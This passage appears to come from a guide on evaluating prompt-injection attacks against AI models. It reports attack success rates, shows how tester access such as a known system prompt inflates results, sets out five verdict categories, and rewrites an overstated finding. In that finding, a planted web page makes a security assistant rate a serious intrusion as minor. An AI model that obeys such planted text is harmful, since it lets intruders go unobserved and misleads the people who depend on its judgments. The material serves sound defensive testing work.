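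Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for coding. It succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1. With the detectors on, its success rate against Fable 5.1 was 12.80%. Opus 5's rate for a single attempt was 0.4% on the benchmark, but this test used different scenarios and a much better-prepared attacker. Anthropic calls this threat model highly permissive because the attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios that the test used. Real attackers usually don't know the target deployment, and each further attempt makes detection more likely.

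Results from one setting may not carry over to another, even for the same model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a coding environment. When it operated a computer's graphical interface without safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200.

Developers also measure different things. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks made through connectors. Its score can't be compared directly with a rate for 200 adapted attempts.

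Published rates are most useful for deciding which attacks to test and how many runs to plan. They can't replace a test of the deployment, and they go out of date quickly. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on November 9, about two months after the system card.

### When the tester had more access than the attacker

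Testers often have access that the attacker would lack. The report should name each piece of extra access. The tester can then remove it and repeat the test, or state that the claim depends on it.

Suppose a tester of the security assistant read its system prompt, saw its severity score after each draft of the planted text, and pasted the finished page directly into its input. The tester can easily remove the advantage of direct input by publishing the page and letting the assistant fetch it. But the tester can't forget the prompt or the scores, so a colleague who has never seen them can write a new text.

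Removing one grant at a time helps show which ones matter, but the final test should remove all of them together. Suppose the attack succeeds 12% of the time with both the prompt and the scores, 11% without the prompt, 10% without the scores, and 1% without either. Removing either grant alone makes little difference, because the tester can use the other to work out what the assistant responds to. Someone who saw only the first three results might conclude that an outsider, who has neither, would do almost as well as the tester.

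If the tester can't repeat the test, perhaps because time has run out, the finding should state the condition the attack depends on, for example "an attacker who has obtained the system prompt can make the assistant miss an intrusion". The tester can add any evidence that the prompt could leak, but shouldn't assume that it will.

### Five possible verdicts

Allahbakhsh and colleagues distinguish five outcomes of a test. The table gives them shorter names and applies each to an invented case.

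| Verdict | When it applies | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A feasible path leads to a violated objective, with enough evidence | Under its live settings, an email assistant sends the customer list to a stranger in 14 of 100 runs with planted text and in none of 100 control runs |
| Conditional | The violation occurs only under particular settings, permissions or other assumptions | An assistant reveals salaries to any employee who asks, but only with an optional payroll connector that the company has switched off |
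| Susceptible | The attacker changes the system's behavior without violating an objective | Hidden text in a CV makes a hiring tool's summary more flattering, but the score that decides who gets an interview stays the same |
| Ordinary failure | The system makes a mistake, but the tester finds no feasible attack | A translation tool drops the word "not" from a contract that nobody has tampered with |
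| None observed | The attacks the tester tried did not violate an objective | A refund chatbot refuses all 60 attempts to get an undeserved refund |

The verdict determines what the owner should do next. A confirmed finding needs a fix or another deliberate decision about the risk. For a conditional finding, keeping the relevant setting off may be enough. Allahbakhsh and colleagues suggest monitoring a susceptible system, testing it further or reducing its authority. They leave ordinary failures to the people responsible for the model's quality.

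Some of these verdicts could easily change. If the hiring tool's objectives include accurate summaries, the flattering summary is a confirmed violation. If someone finds a way to phrase contracts so that the translation tool reliably drops "not", that ordinary failure becomes a possible attack path.

The line between confirmed and conditional findings is less clear, because nearly every finding depends on some configuration. It seems sensible to call a finding confirmed if the tester has checked that its conditions hold in the deployed system, and conditional if they don't hold or nobody has checked.

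Allahbakhsh and colleagues set no minimum success rate for a confirmed finding. They consider a single anomalous output weak evidence unless the violation is severe and the path is clear. This is reasonable, since one irreversible payment to a thief is enough reason for a company to act. A frequent failure may matter less if a later control reliably catches it.

A report of "none observed" should always include the number of runs and a description of the attacks. For the refund chatbot, 60 refusals without a success are still consistent with a success rate of almost 5%. If customers made 10,000 similar attempts a month, the chatbot could grant nearly 500 undeserved refunds.

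### Rewriting an overstated finding

Suppose a tester reports: "Critical: anyone on the internet can take control of the security assistant. Prompt injection succeeds 72% of the time." The test showed only that a planted web page can make the assistant underrate an intrusion. The planted text succeeded in 12 of 100 runs, and the tester calculated 72% as the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, assuming the attempts are independent. The tester had also read the system prompt before writing the text.

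After a colleague who hasn't seen the prompt repeats the test with a new text, the tester could support this version:

> An outsider without an account can make the security assistant rate a serious intrusion as minor by planting instructions on a website involved in the intrusion. The assistant is meant to escalate serious incidents, so this could let an intruder continue unobserved. On December 1, 2026, the attack succeeded in 9 of 100 runs, and the true rate under these conditions is probably between 5% and 16%. In 100 control runs with a harmless page at the same address, the assistant escalated the incident every time. The test system had the same model version, system prompt, tools and filters as production, and it fetched the page itself. For the nine successful runs, we saw in the logs that the planted text reached the model and that no analyst opened the incident. The person who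 wrote the text had not seen the system prompt or the assistant's scores. We did not test repeated attempts against the same company, and an intruder whose first attempt fails may not get another. We rate this path as confirmed. Giving the assistant a numerical reputation score instead of the page's text would close it, but not paths through filenames or other log entries.
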